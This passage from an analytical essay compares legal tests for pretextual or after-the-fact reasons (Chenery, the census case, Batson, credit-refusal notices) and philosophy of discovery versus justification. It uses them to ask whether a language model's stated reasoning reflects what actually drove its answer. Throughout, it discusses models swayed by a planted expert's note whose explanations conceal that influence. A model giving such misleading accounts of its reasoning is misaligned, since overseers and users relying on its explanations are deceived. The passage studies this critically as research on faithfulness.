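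That question now depends on the building's front entrance. Legg also wrote, in paragraph 21, that police saw the suspect leave and re-enter through it. The State says that this entrance leads only to Apartment 1. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) replies that Legg never told the judge so, and that nothing else in the affidavit connects the man on the video to a particular apartment in the three-storey building. The brief slightly understates what would remain, since Legg also wrote that the gunman ran towards the building on the night of the shooting, but that doesn't point to a particular apartment either. If the State is right about the entrance, police could perhaps have written a sound affidavit without using face recognition, but the court has to judge the one Legg wrote.

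It is harder to say how strongly an honest version of paragraph 20 would have supported the warrant. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Tolbert's match had some corroboration. The software compared the stills with an enormous collection of faces from the web, and one of the people it returned was apparently on parole at the building detectives were already watching. That would be a remarkable coincidence if the match were wrong, unless whoever picked Tolbert from the results already knew about the building. The defence also disputes that the parole record showed this address. If Legg had disclosed all this, the judge considering the warrant could have weighed it and might have signed.

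In a Minnesota burglary case, an analyst picked Gerald Archambault from 20 booking photos returned by face-recognition software. In a 2024 ruling, which the ACLU attached to its brief, the judge excluded the match because the process was not reliable enough. But the judge refused to dismiss the charge, because police also had an independent tip naming Archambault and that was enough for probable cause.

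### The expert's note

The model that answers B when shown an expert's note would fail the first part of the test in *Murray*. It answers C without the note, so the note made the difference, however good the derivation looks. A model's answer can vary from run to run, so a fair test would compare how often it answers B with and without the note. If it answered B nine times in ten with the note and eight times in ten without it, it would probably have given most of its B answers without the note.

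For the second part, the reader plays the magistrate's role and decides whether to accept B. The derivation leaves out the note, so the expert's authority cannot sway the reader directly. But the note can still affect the reader indirectly if the reasoner accepted a doubtful step in the derivation because of it. The closest legal comparison is an officer who leaves an illegal search out of his affidavit but describes an ambiguous observation more confidently because of what he saw in the search.

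The method from *Franks* can help with that. Suppose the derivation correctly rules out A and D, then rules out C with a false claim. Striking that claim leaves both B and C, so the derivation no longer supports B. If the model had also given a sound reason against C, the derivation would still support B. The next step is to add the missing fact that the prompt contained a note favouring B. This fact shouldn't change the reader's confidence in a step they can check, such as a calculation. But it should lower their confidence in a step that rests on the model's judgement, such as a remark that C is "less plausible", because the model might have judged otherwise without the note.

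An answer can fail the test in *Murray* and still pass the one in *Franks*. The note may have produced B even though the corrected derivation proves it. A court might have to exclude comparable evidence to deter illegal searches, but a reader who only wants to know whether B is right doesn't have that reason to reject the proof and should accept it.

Scalia and Marshall also disagreed, in their footnotes, about what "anyway" means. Marshall asked whether the agents would have sought a warrant if they had broken in and found the warehouse empty. Scalia called this irrelevant, since a court needs to know only what would have happened without the break-in. For a model, deleting the note is Scalia's test, and rewriting it so that the expert favours D is closer to Marshall's. A model might answer B with the original note or with no note, but switch to D when the note's expert favours D. By Scalia's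 standard, its original answer did not depend on the note. The switch would still matter to someone deciding whether to let the model see other people's opinions before it answers.

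## How courts treat reasons supplied after a decision

Courts often hear reasons that were first given after a decision was challenged, and they accept some and reject others. An appeals court will uphold a lower court's judgment for a reason the lower court never considered, but it will not normally uphold a government agency's decision for a reason the agency never considered. An employer who discovers a good reason for a dismissal afterwards cannot use it to excuse the dismissal, but may have to pay less compensation because of it.

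### Holding an agency to its own reasons

The rule for agencies comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, needed the Commission's approval to reorganise. While its plans were under review, its managers bought 12,407 of its 159,269 preferred shares for about $328,000. Under the plan they then proposed, those shares would have become stock with a book value of about $1.16 million. The Commission approved the reorganisation only on condition that the managers surrender the shares at cost plus 4% interest.

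The Commission conceded that the managers had bought openly and at a fair price. It ruled against them because it believed that courts had long forbidden people in positions of trust to trade in this way. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the majority, found that courts had set no such rule. The Commission's lawyers also defended the ruling by citing its experience of reorganisations and managers' control over their timing. Frankfurter accepted that the Commission might have adopted a policy on that basis, but found that it had not done so. He held that a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted.

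Frankfurter gave two reasons for this. Congress had asked the Commission, not the courts, to decide what was fair to investors, so upholding the order on the new ground would have required judges to make a policy choice for the Commission. Judges also cannot review a decision properly unless they know what it rested on. An appeals court can replace a lower court's legal reasoning because it has authority to decide the same legal question, but it can't make a finding of fact reserved for a jury. Frankfurter thought an agency's policy judgments deserved similar treatment.

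The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) applied the rule to reasons that came from an official rather than a lawyer. In September 2017, Acting Secretary Elaine Duke ended DACA, a programme that gave protection from deportation and permission to work to about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. Her only stated reason was that the programme was illegal. After a court found her explanation inadequate, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a second memorandum. Nielsen kept Duke's decision but added that doubts about the programme's legality were reason enough to end it, as were several policy considerations, including the message ending it would send about enforcement.

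Chief Justice John Roberts refused to consider the additions. Nielsen could have explained Duke's original reason more fully, or she could have made a new decision for new reasons, following the required procedures. She chose to leave Duke's decision in place, so she was limited to Duke's reason. Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that the rule restricts what lawyers may argue in court, not what the responsible official may say. Roberts replied that the problem was "the timing, not the speaker".

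Duke's own reason was not enough. The legal objection concerned work permits and other benefits, but she had ended the protection from deportation as well, without explaining why. She also had not considered how much people had come to rely on the programme.

The government complained that making Nielsen issue a new decision would be "an idle and useless formality". The later history of *Chenery* gives this objection some force. When the managers won in 1943, Justice Hugo Black dissented because he thought the Court was merely requiring the Commission "to use more words". According to the D.C. Circuit's *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission*, the Commission heard no new evidence when it got the case back, and it reaffirmed its order in February 1945. Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *SEC v. Chenery Corp* upheld the result, now that the Commission had based it on its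 own judgment.

Roberts replied to the government that people affected by a decision need to know the reasons in time to answer them. If an agency can keep adding reasons, its opponents have to chase "a moving target", and nobody can be confident that the latest reason is more than a convenient position for a lawsuit. Three courts had already found fault with Duke's explanation before Nielsen offered hers. Having to decide again can also change the outcome. The Trump administration left office in January 2021 without ending DACA. It had only seven months left after the ruling, so this is weak evidence that anyone reconsidered, but it shows that the result of a second decision isn't always settled in advance.

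However, the rule in *Chenery* requires only that an agency give its reasons in time, and those reasons may not be the real ones. Officials comply with the rule even if they choose a policy in January, spend February looking for a justification and announce both in March.

### Evidence that the decision came first

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a decision whose stated reason appeared to have been supplied afterward. In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Census Bureau had advised against the question, predicting that 5.1% fewer noncitizen households would respond. The Court held that Ross could reasonably disagree with the Bureau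 and had adequately explained why he did. It still sent the decision back because it did not believe that the Justice Department's request explained why Ross had added the question.

The evidence came largely from more than 12,000 pages of internal documents. Ross began trying to add the question about a week after taking office, and nothing from that period mentioned the Voting Rights Act. His policy director didn't know why Ross wanted the question, but thought it was his own job to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration office to request the question. When neither did, he asked staff whether Ross could add it without a request.

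The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers showed interest only after Ross himself contacted the Attorney General. Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to the Justice Department's request letter. The Justice Department then declined to meet with the Census Bureau about other ways to get the data it had supposedly asked for.

Roberts, again writing for the majority, objected that the only reason Ross gave, the Voting Rights Act, "seems to have been contrived". If courts accepted such reasons, he argued, there would be little point in requiring agencies to explain themselves. He didn't object to Ross arriving with a preference or to his staff looking for legal grounds to support it, and he would not have objected if Ross had also had political reasons alongside the stated one.

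Justice Clarence Thomas, in partial dissent, replied that the documents showed at most that Ross wanted the question before he settled on this reason for it. People often favour a policy and then find another good reason for it. Thomas thought a court could reject a stated reason as pretext only if it had played no part in the decision, and he saw no proof of that.

Thomas was right that the order of events could not settle the matter, but some of the evidence also bore on whether the decision depended on the request. The director had asked about acting without any request, which suggests that Ross's department might have gone ahead even if the Justice Department had refused. The refusal to discuss alternatives suggests that the data mattered less than the question itself. Neither fact is conclusive, but together they make it hard to believe that the request led to the decision. The government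 soon abandoned its plan to add the question, and the Congressional Research Service (2019) thought this had probably made the remaining lawsuits moot.

### What an employer knew, and what it would have done

Employment disputes often involve a decision with several possible reasons, one of them unlawful. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977) concerned Doyle, an untenured Ohio teacher who had argued with cafeteria staff about how much spaghetti they served him, sworn at students and made an obscene gesture to two girls. He had also told a radio station about a memorandum on how teachers should dress. The school board did not renew his contract, and when he asked why, the superintendent listed the call to the radio station and the obscene gesture.

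The call was constitutionally protected speech. A trial court ordered the board to take Doyle back because the call had played a "substantial part" in its decision. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for a unanimous Court, disagreed. If the board would have dropped Doyle over the other incidents anyway, reinstating him would leave him better off than if he had never called the station. Under Rehnquist's test, the employee must first show that protected conduct was a motivating factor. The employer can then escape liability by proving that it would probably have made the same decision without that conduct. This is close to the reasoning in *Murray*, where the Court wanted to leave the police neither better nor worse off for having broken the law.

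Doyle could prove his part of the case largely because the superintendent had been candid. If the letter had mentioned only the gesture, the board would have had an acceptable reason in writing, and Doyle would have had to uncover the other reason. A rule that punishes bad motives gives people a reason to hide them, so courts also need ways to detect pretext.

The board knew about the gesture when it made its decision, but the employer in the U.S. Supreme Court case *McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publishing Co.* (1995) learned of its best reason only after the dismissal. The newspaper dismissed Christine McKennon, who was 62 and had worked there for about 30 years, in what it called a workforce reduction. She sued for age discrimination. During the lawsuit, the newspaper learned that she had copied company documents. It argued that it would have dismissed her for that anyway and therefore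 owed her nothing.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, also writing for a unanimous Court, rejected the argument because the newspaper could not have been motivated by something it did not know. But he held that an employee normally cannot get her job back or receive compensation for future earnings if the employer proves that the misconduct was serious enough that it would have dismissed her for that alone. She can still recover the pay she lost between her dismissal and the employer's discovery of the misconduct.

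The employer's actual motive determines whether it did wrong, and the later discovery affects only what should happen next. The same distinction could be useful when a model gives a bad reason for a good recommendation. A sound argument discovered afterwards may be a reason to follow the recommendation, but not to trust the model's account of how it reached that recommendation.

### Comparing jurors

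Courts have had especially long practice at detecting pretext in jury selection. American trial lawyers may use peremptory strikes to remove a limited number of potential jurors without giving a reason. *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) made an exception for strikes based on race. If the circumstances suggest discrimination, the prosecutor must give a race-neutral reason, and the judge must decide whether it is the real one. Almost any race-neutral reason is acceptable when the prosecutor first states it, so the outcome depends mostly on whether the judge believes it.

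*Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005) concerned a murder trial in which Dallas prosecutors used strikes to remove ten of the eleven Black people still eligible for the jury. One of them, Billy Jean Fields, strongly supported the death penalty. The prosecutor told the judge that Fields would not vote for a death sentence if he thought the defendant could be rehabilitated. This misdescribed what Fields had said, and when the defence pointed that out, the prosecutor brought up the criminal record of Fields's brother instead. The Supreme Court also found that prosecutors had accepted some people who were not Black and who expressed similar views about rehabilitation.

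Justice David Souter, writing for the majority, treated the switch to the brother as an afterthought. He also held that if a prosecutor's stated reason fails, judges may not uphold the strike by supplying a better one. The rule resembles the one in *Chenery* but has a different purpose. Courts have as much authority as anyone to say what a good reason for a strike would be, but a reason invented by a judge would not be evidence of why the prosecutor removed Fields.

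Private notes added evidence in *Foster v. Chatman* (2016). Georgia prosecutors struck all four Black people remaining in the jury pool before Timothy Foster's murder trial in 1987. Nearly twenty years later, Foster's lawyers obtained the prosecution's file through a public records request. On copies of the jury list, someone had highlighted the names of the Black candidates in green. Another page, headed "definite NO's", began with the names of the five Black candidates who had qualified to serve.

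One of the five was Marilyn Garrett. The prosecutor had told the trial court that he decided to strike her at the last minute, which was hard to believe given the list. He also said that Garrett, who was 34, was too close in age to Foster, who was in his late teens, yet he accepted a white juror aged 21. The State eventually suggested that prosecutors had marked the names only to prepare for an accusation of discrimination. The Court rejected this explanation, partly because nobody had offered it before in almost thirty years of litigation.

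Each kind of evidence has weaknesses. Notes are persuasive because their author was not writing for a judge, but a careful person may keep none. Foster spent decades on death row before his lawyers saw the notes in his case. A changed explanation may be a lie, or it may be a true reason the speaker forgot to mention earlier. The prosecutor's new reason for striking Fields looked suspect because it came just after the first one was discredited.

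Comparing jurors doesn't require a written record, but no two jurors are identical, so a prosecutor can always find some difference to explain why they were treated differently. The majority in *Miller-El* therefore refused to require that the compared jurors match exactly.

### When any adequate reason will do

Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that courts are unusually strict with agencies. Courts regularly uphold laws on grounds Congress never stated, and judgments for which a lower court gave the wrong reasons. In *Whren*, similarly, a traffic offence justified the stop regardless of the officers' real motives. Stack argues that the stricter rule for agencies reflects more than distrust of their lawyers.

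Frankfurter's explanation accounts for much of the difference. A judge who can settle a question independently doesn't need to know how someone else reached the answer. But when the law leaves a choice to a particular official, that official has to make it, and a judge can't make it for them by supplying a better argument. The actual reason matters even more in discrimination cases, because it makes the act unlawful. Depending on the contract, an employer may dismiss someone for copying documents or for no reason at all, but may not dismiss them because they are 62.

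The same distinction applies to what people want from a model. Someone who asks for a proof and can check it is in much the same position as an appeals court, but someone who asks which of two job applicants is stronger is relying on the model's judgment. A list of the chosen applicant's real strengths doesn't show that the model chose that applicant because of them, and a model could perhaps have produced an equally good list for the other applicant.

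### Telling people why they were refused credit

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle an applicant who is refused credit to the specific principal reasons, even when nobody suspects discrimination. The lender cannot simply reply that the applicant's credit score was too low. The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to describe the factors "actually considered or scored". If a lender tells an applicant that her income was too low when it actually objected to her short credit history, she may waste a year trying to fix the wrong problem. She also loses the chance to correct any errors in the lender's record of her credit history.

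The main reason for a refusal is easy to identify when a lender refuses everyone below a certain income. With a points system, someone has to decide which of many factors were the principal ones. The commentary allows a lender to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just qualified, or among all applicants, and to report the factors with the largest shortfalls.

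These methods can give different answers. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 30 for credit history. People who only just qualified average 35 and 40, so compared with them her larger shortfall is in income, by 15 points to 10. All applicants together average 38 and 50, so compared with that group her larger shortfall is in credit history, by 20 points to 18. The lender scored both factors, but she would try to improve a different one depending on which answer she received.

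Machine-learning models make this harder, because the effect of one factor can depend on many others and there may be no separate points to compare. Lenders often use a second method to estimate how much each factor contributed to a refusal. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees the regulation, said that a lender may not use a model so complex that it cannot give specific and accurate reasons. The Bureau also warned that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy. The circular interpreted an existing duty, so lenders would still owe applicants the actual reasons if the Bureau withdrew the circular.

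A lender that used a language model to decide on loans and write refusal letters would face the same requirement. The model could easily write that an applicant's income was too low, and her income might well be low. To know whether the letter was accurate, the lender would have to find out whether income had affected the refusal, for instance by giving the model the same application with a higher income.

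## Does it matter how a conclusion was reached?

A lender that refuses credit owes the applicant its actual reasons, but a mathematician can publish a proof without explaining how she thought of it. Many philosophers of science have treated the mathematician's position as the normal one. They separate the context of discovery (how someone reached an idea) from the context of justification (what supports it), and hold that only the support matters when deciding whether to accept the idea.

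The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the two terms in *Experience and Prediction* (1938) to separate the theory of knowledge from psychology. He observed that real thinking is vague and often skips steps that a complete argument would need, so no theory could be logically complete and also describe how people think. He proposed that philosophers instead study a "rational reconstruction", the reasoning as it ought to have gone. His example was the difference between how a mathematician finds a theorem and how he presents it to the public. Reichenbach did not consider a reconstruction flawed just because nobody had really thought that way.

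This doesn't permit every argument that reaches the right conclusion. Reichenbach required the reconstruction to correspond to the actual thinking, and he expected people who read a reconstruction of their own thoughts to feel that they finally understood what they had meant. Such a reconstruction tidies up reasons the person already had. An officer who follows a car because of a secret tip and then reports a broken tail light as the reason has substituted a different one.

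Karl Popper had made much the same distinction in 1934, in the book later translated as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He left "the act of conceiving or inventing a theory" to psychologists. Nickles (2006), in *Heuristic appraisal*, calls the English title ironic, since Popper believed that discovery has no logic. Neither Popper nor Reichenbach counted a theory's origin in its favor, but they disagreed about justification itself. Reichenbach thought evidence could make a theory probable, while Popper thought a theory could only survive attempts to refute it.

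The stock example is August Kekulé, who proposed in 1865 that the six carbon atoms of benzene form a ring. Twenty-five years later he told an audience that the idea had come to him while he dozed by the fire and dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. The dream is not evidence about benzene, but chemists could test the ring by counting compounds. If the six positions on the ring are equivalent, replacing one hydrogen atom with chlorine should give the same compound whichever atom is replaced, and replacing two should give exactly three compounds. Chemists found those numbers. Some historians doubt that Kekulé ever had the dream, but the evidence for the ring is the same either way.

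### The argument that origin is irrelevant

The reasoning behind this view has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Support is a relation between a claim and the evidence for it.
2. That relation holds, or fails to hold, however anyone came to think of the claim.
3. So the origin of a claim can neither add to its support nor take any away.

Whether a claim is supported depends on the evidence for it, but that evidence can include how someone arrived at the claim. Suppose an experienced mushroom hunter glances at a mushroom and says it is edible before she can say why. Her impression is evidence because her impressions of mushrooms are usually right. A small child's impression would be almost no evidence. Kekulé's dream is not evidence because dreams have no record of being right about molecules, but if a chemist's dreams did have such a record, they would deserve some attention.

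A fixed body of evidence supports a claim equally well however anyone thought of the claim. But a claim's origin often affects which evidence people collect and report. Someone who wanted the conclusion from the start may stop looking as soon as they find something in its favour. Their selection can be weaker than it looks because it may leave out other evidence.

The conclusion therefore follows only when the evidence is complete and includes any facts about origin that bear on the truth. A reader who has only a written argument rarely has all that evidence.

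### Whether the two contexts can be separated

Other critics objected that discovery is more orderly than Popper allowed. In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), the American philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson pointed to Johannes Kepler's discovery that Mars moves in an ellipse. Kepler spent years studying the planet's recorded positions. He gave up a circular orbit because its predictions were off by about a quarter of the width of the full moon, then tried an oval before settling on the ellipse. Hanson thought such reasoning had a recognisable form. A surprising fact turns up, a certain hypothesis would make it unsurprising, and so there is reason to take the hypothesis seriously.

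The usual reply is that the hypothesis already appears in the middle of Hanson's pattern, so the pattern cannot explain how Kepler came to think of it. Hanson had described how an idea is assessed early on rather than how it is invented. Such an assessment is still useful because nobody can test every idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* treats what makes a hypothesis worth developing and testing as a philosophical problem in its own right. A hypothesis's origin is plainly relevant to that problem, since a laboratory with money for one experiment has good reason to prefer a hunch from a chemist whose earlier hunches proved right.

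Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher known for his account of scientific revolutions, made a more radical criticism. He argued that scientists choose between theories by standards such as accuracy, simplicity and scope, but weigh these standards differently, partly because of their personal histories. If he is right, personal background affects which theories scientists accept as well as which ones they invent.

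Kuhn also noticed that textbooks tend to give the wrong reasons for scientific beliefs. They present Foucault's pendulum as evidence that the Earth rotates. It is excellent evidence, but Foucault first showed it in 1851, when no scientist still needed convincing. A student learns a good reason to believe that the Earth rotates but may get a false idea of what persuaded astronomers.

Kuhn accepted some versions of the distinction between discovery and justification and rejected others, according to Aufrecht (2010) in *Values in Science*. He could do both because people use the same pair of terms for several distinctions, as Hoyningen-Huene explains in *Context of Discovery versus Context of Justification and Thomas Kuhn*, drawing on his 1987 analysis. One distinction is about time, with scientists first inventing a theory and then testing it. Another separates describing from evaluating, so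 asking how Kepler came to believe in elliptical orbits is different from asking whether he was right to believe in them.

Kepler tested ideas throughout, so his work is a counterexample to the claim that discovery and justification happen at different times. Describing how he reached a conclusion is still distinct from evaluating it, because a historian can do both for the same afternoon's work. But this distinction is too weak to show that a conclusion's origin is irrelevant, since the answer to one question can help answer a different one. How a factory made a thermometer is a different question from how warm the room is, but anyone who learns that the factory never calibrated the thermometer should trust its reading less.

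### When an appeal to origin is fair

The genetic fallacy is rejecting or accepting a claim merely because of where it came from. "You only think smoking causes cancer because your mother told you" may correctly describe how you formed the belief, but anyone can read the medical studies that support it.

The same kind of remark is fair when the listener has been relying on the source. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) starts from the fact that most of what people believe comes from what others tell them. If a car salesman says that a car has never broken down, his commission is a reason to doubt him. If he hands over all the repair records, his commission matters much less. The "Including Ourselves" in the title is a useful warning, because a buyer who badly wants the car may be a poor judge of the salesman.

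Debunking arguments apply this kind of doubt to whole classes of belief, on the grounds that what causes the beliefs has no connection with whether they are true. The best-known example concerns morality. Natural selection favoured people who felt obliged to feed their children, because those children survived, and it would have done so whether or not there are any moral facts. The debunker argues that if this fully explains the feeling, the feeling could be correct only by coincidence.

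Richard Joyce defends an argument of this type in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) and illustrates it with an imaginary pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Someone who discovers that their belief came from the pill has learned nothing about Waterloo, so they have no reason to think the belief false. But they should stop being confident of it until they find some evidence.

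White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, is more sceptical about how much such discoveries matter. He begins with an example in which he believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. His memory is both a cause of the belief and a reason for it. A debunker points to a cause that is not a reason, and White doubts that learning of such a cause does much by itself to undermine the belief.

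The philosopher G. A. Cohen realised that he accepted a philosophical distinction because he had studied at Oxford, and that he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. On White's approach, Cohen should worry because able philosophers at Harvard disagree with him, and their disagreement would be just as worrying if he had never wondered why he sided with Oxford.

White's approach works better for Cohen than for the pill. Nobody needs to disagree about Waterloo for the pill to be a problem, since the person who took it has nothing else to go on. Cohen had arguments that he could read again. Yet rereading might not have settled the matter, because his sense of which arguments are good also came partly from Oxford. The more a belief rests on trained judgment, and the less on grounds that anyone can examine, the more its cause matters. (Having good grounds and believing because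 of them are also different things.)

A real expert's opinion is connected with the truth, so a model that answers B because of an expert's note may have a well-founded answer, even if its explanation is misleading. The note's influence therefore does not always debunk the answer. In Zaman and Srivastava's experiments, however, the imaginary professor favoured an option only because the model had not picked it. That note was no guide to the right answer, and a reader who knew this would have good reason to discount any B that depended on it.

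### The judge's hunch

Lawyers have had the same dispute about judges. In *The Judgment Intuitive*, Hutcheson (1929) frankly describes how he decided cases as a federal trial judge in Texas. In hard cases, he studied all the material, brooded over it and waited for a hunch, which he called "that intuitive flash of understanding". He compared himself with Judge Bridlegoose, a Rabelais character who reads every document carefully and then rolls dice. Hutcheson separated the decision from the "apologia" for it, the written opinion in which the judge explains or excuses it.

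In one patent case, the lawyers disagreed about whether a device was a true invention or a mere mechanical improvement. Hutcheson said he would wait to see whether he felt a flash of insight in response to the inventor's. He did, and he then wrote an opinion to support the hunch. By his account, the hunch satisfied the lawyer who believed in hunches, and the legal reasoning satisfied the other.

Hutcheson's hunches about ship collisions had to fit the evidence. Each crew would swear that the other ship was to blame, so he replayed the collision in his head, with every witness where the testimony placed them, until a hunch rearranged the scene so that it worked. In the patent case he had much less to check his hunch against, because he thought no objective test could reliably identify an invention.

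Hutcheson argued that a judge's hunches are more trustworthy than a lawyer's, because the lawyer follows only those that help his client, while the judge follows his wherever they lead. This is fair until the judge decides. After that, the judge works much as the lawyer does, since by Hutcheson's own account he becomes an advocate for the solution and searches through legal categories for one that supports "his desired result".

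Reasons a judge looks for after reaching a conclusion can still control the result. Jerome Frank, who shared much of Hutcheson's view, wrote in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930) that people usually begin with a vague conclusion and then look for premises to support it. If they find none that satisfy them, they give the conclusion up, unless they are "arbitrary or mad". Hutcheson had less faith in this check. He knew judges who made sound decisions, but higher courts hardly ever upheld those decisions for the reasons the judges gave.

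In *The Judicial Decision* (1961), the American philosopher Richard Wasserstrom replied that such accounts do not count against the written opinion. Silveira (2014) explains in *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions* that Wasserstrom hoped to reconcile the legal realists, including Hutcheson and Frank, with the formalists, who presented legal reasoning as deduction from rules. He thought the realists were describing how judges discover a result, while the formalists were describing how judges justify it.

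Wasserstrom asked his readers to imagine a scientist who writes 1,000 chemical formulas on slips of paper, draws one from a hat and declares it a vaccine against cancer. This is an absurd way to choose a formula, but it doesn't affect whether the vaccine works, which tests will show. A judge may likewise reach a result by any route, as long as he can justify it by something other than a hunch before he announces it. On this view the opinion reports how the judge justified the result, so it can leave out any hunch that led him there without misleading anyone who understands what opinions are for.

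The vaccine comparison makes legal justification seem like a stricter test than it is. A competent judge can sometimes write a respectable opinion for either side, whereas a vaccine cannot both pass and fail the same test. In such cases, the opinion is little evidence that the right side won, and the judge's hunch may have decided the case. Neil MacCormick, a Scottish legal theorist who kept Wasserstrom's distinction, answered that judges must then compare the rival rulings by their consequences and by how well each fits the rest of the law. This rules out some results, but comparing consequences also requires judgment.

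Silveira proposes asking separately about reasons, acts and processes. Reaching a decision and writing an opinion are always different acts, but the reasons may or may not differ, since a judge can write down the considerations that actually moved her or others that she found later. Wasserstrom's separation of two procedures therefore leaves open whether the judge's opinion states the reasons that actually influenced her decision.

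Silveira also describes two opposing views of whether this matters. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought a decision need only conform to the right reasons, even if the judge reached it by luck. Ronald Dworkin thought that in very hard cases people should ask whether the judge decided responsibly. Dworkin's view is more convincing when a good opinion could have been written for either side, because readers then cannot tell from the opinion alone whether the judge chose well.

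A hunch could also count in a decision's favour. Ralli (2025), in *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition*, treats intuition as a skill and says that good intuition repeatedly leads people to the correct path. A judge with that skill would resemble the mushroom hunter, whose first impression is evidence. But the mushroom hunter finds out when she is wrong, whereas a judge may hear that a higher court disagreed, which is a much less direct test.

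### A counterexample that anyone can check

The clearest recent case for ignoring how a conclusion was reached comes from mathematics. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, is false. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* quotes his post in its headline. He had found a counterexample using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

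The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near a point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map sends points that are close enough together to different places. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first, so no two points, however far apart, end up in the same place.

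The counterexample is a map of three variables:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends all three of the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who remembers school algebra can check this. For (1, −3/2, 13/2), for example, the last entry is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Calculating the determinant by hand takes longer but is also routine.

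The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, calls verifying the counterexample "extremely quick", but he thinks it highly unlikely that a brute-force search would have found the map. For a map this complicated, more than a thousand coefficients in the determinant would have to vanish, far more than the number of coefficients anyone could adjust.

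How Fable found the map doesn't affect whether the conjecture is false. Fable may have reasoned its way there, made a lucky guess, or tried and discarded a million other maps first. A single counterexample refutes a general claim no matter how many failed attempts came before it. Earlier failures would weaken the evidence if Fable had been testing drugs and one had finally done well in a single trial.

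The explanation came later, and Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen (2026) complain in *Jacobian Conjecture* that the AI supplied none. They explain which combinations of variables appear in the map, but not its coefficients. Tao presents a geometric construction that yields essentially the whole map, including the coefficients. It starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of the three can be the linear polynomial, which is why the map sends three different points to the same place. Even so, one step works out so conveniently that Tao calls it a miracle and says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

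Tao describes the geometric account as retroactive, so readers shouldn't mistake it for the way Fable found the map. If Fable had printed the same account as a record of its own reasoning, the conjecture would still be false and the mathematics just as good. But the record might have been wrong, and it would then have misled anyone who wanted to know how AI models make discoveries.

### What has to be open to inspection

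Reichenbach's argument works for the counterexample because readers can see every premise and check every step without trusting whoever found the map. They also need not worry about what was left out, because further information never makes a valid proof invalid.

Most evidence is less secure than that. Footprints under a broken window suggest a burglar until the owner mentions that the glazier came that morning. A reader who is told only about the footprints can judge correctly how strongly they point to a burglar and still be wrong about what all the evidence shows, so that reader has reason to care how the writer chose what to report.

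Inspection sometimes requires tools as well. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked Alpöge's map with Isabelle, a program that verifies each step of a proof. A reader who relies on their work has to trust Isabelle and be satisfied that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture, but doesn't have to trust Fable. The same method could be used to check proofs far too long for anyone to read.

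A reader can usually check only part of an ordinary answer from a language model. Suppose a patient mentions that he is afraid of back surgery, and a model advises him to try physiotherapy first, citing three studies. He can check whether the studies found what the model reports, but he can't see which other studies it left out or why it gave the most weight to the smallest of the three. He has to rely on the model's judgment on those points, so it matters whether it would have given the same advice if he hadn't mentioned his fear.

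## Having a reason and believing for that reason

Two jurors in a murder trial hear the same strong evidence and conclude that the defendant is guilty, which he is. One believes it because of the evidence, and the other because she thinks he looks suspicious. Turri (2010), in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, uses these jurors to introduce a distinction that most theories of knowledge rely on. Both jurors have propositional justification, meaning they have good reasons for the belief. Only the first juror has doxastic justification, meaning she holds the belief for those reasons and holds it properly. "Basing" is the philosophical term for the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone actually holds it.

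If the judge asked both jurors to explain their verdict, they could hand in the same statement. It would describe the evidence accurately and support the verdict equally well in both cases, but it would correctly explain only one juror's decision to convict. A reader can likewise check whether the derivation in the running example supports B without learning whether the model answered B because of it.

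### Three accounts of basing

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, philosophers most often analyse basing as a kind of causing. On this account, a belief is based on a reason if the reason produces or sustains the belief. But the reason has to cause the belief in the right way. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he drops his tea, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped to cause his belief about his leg, but it isn't his reason for it. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

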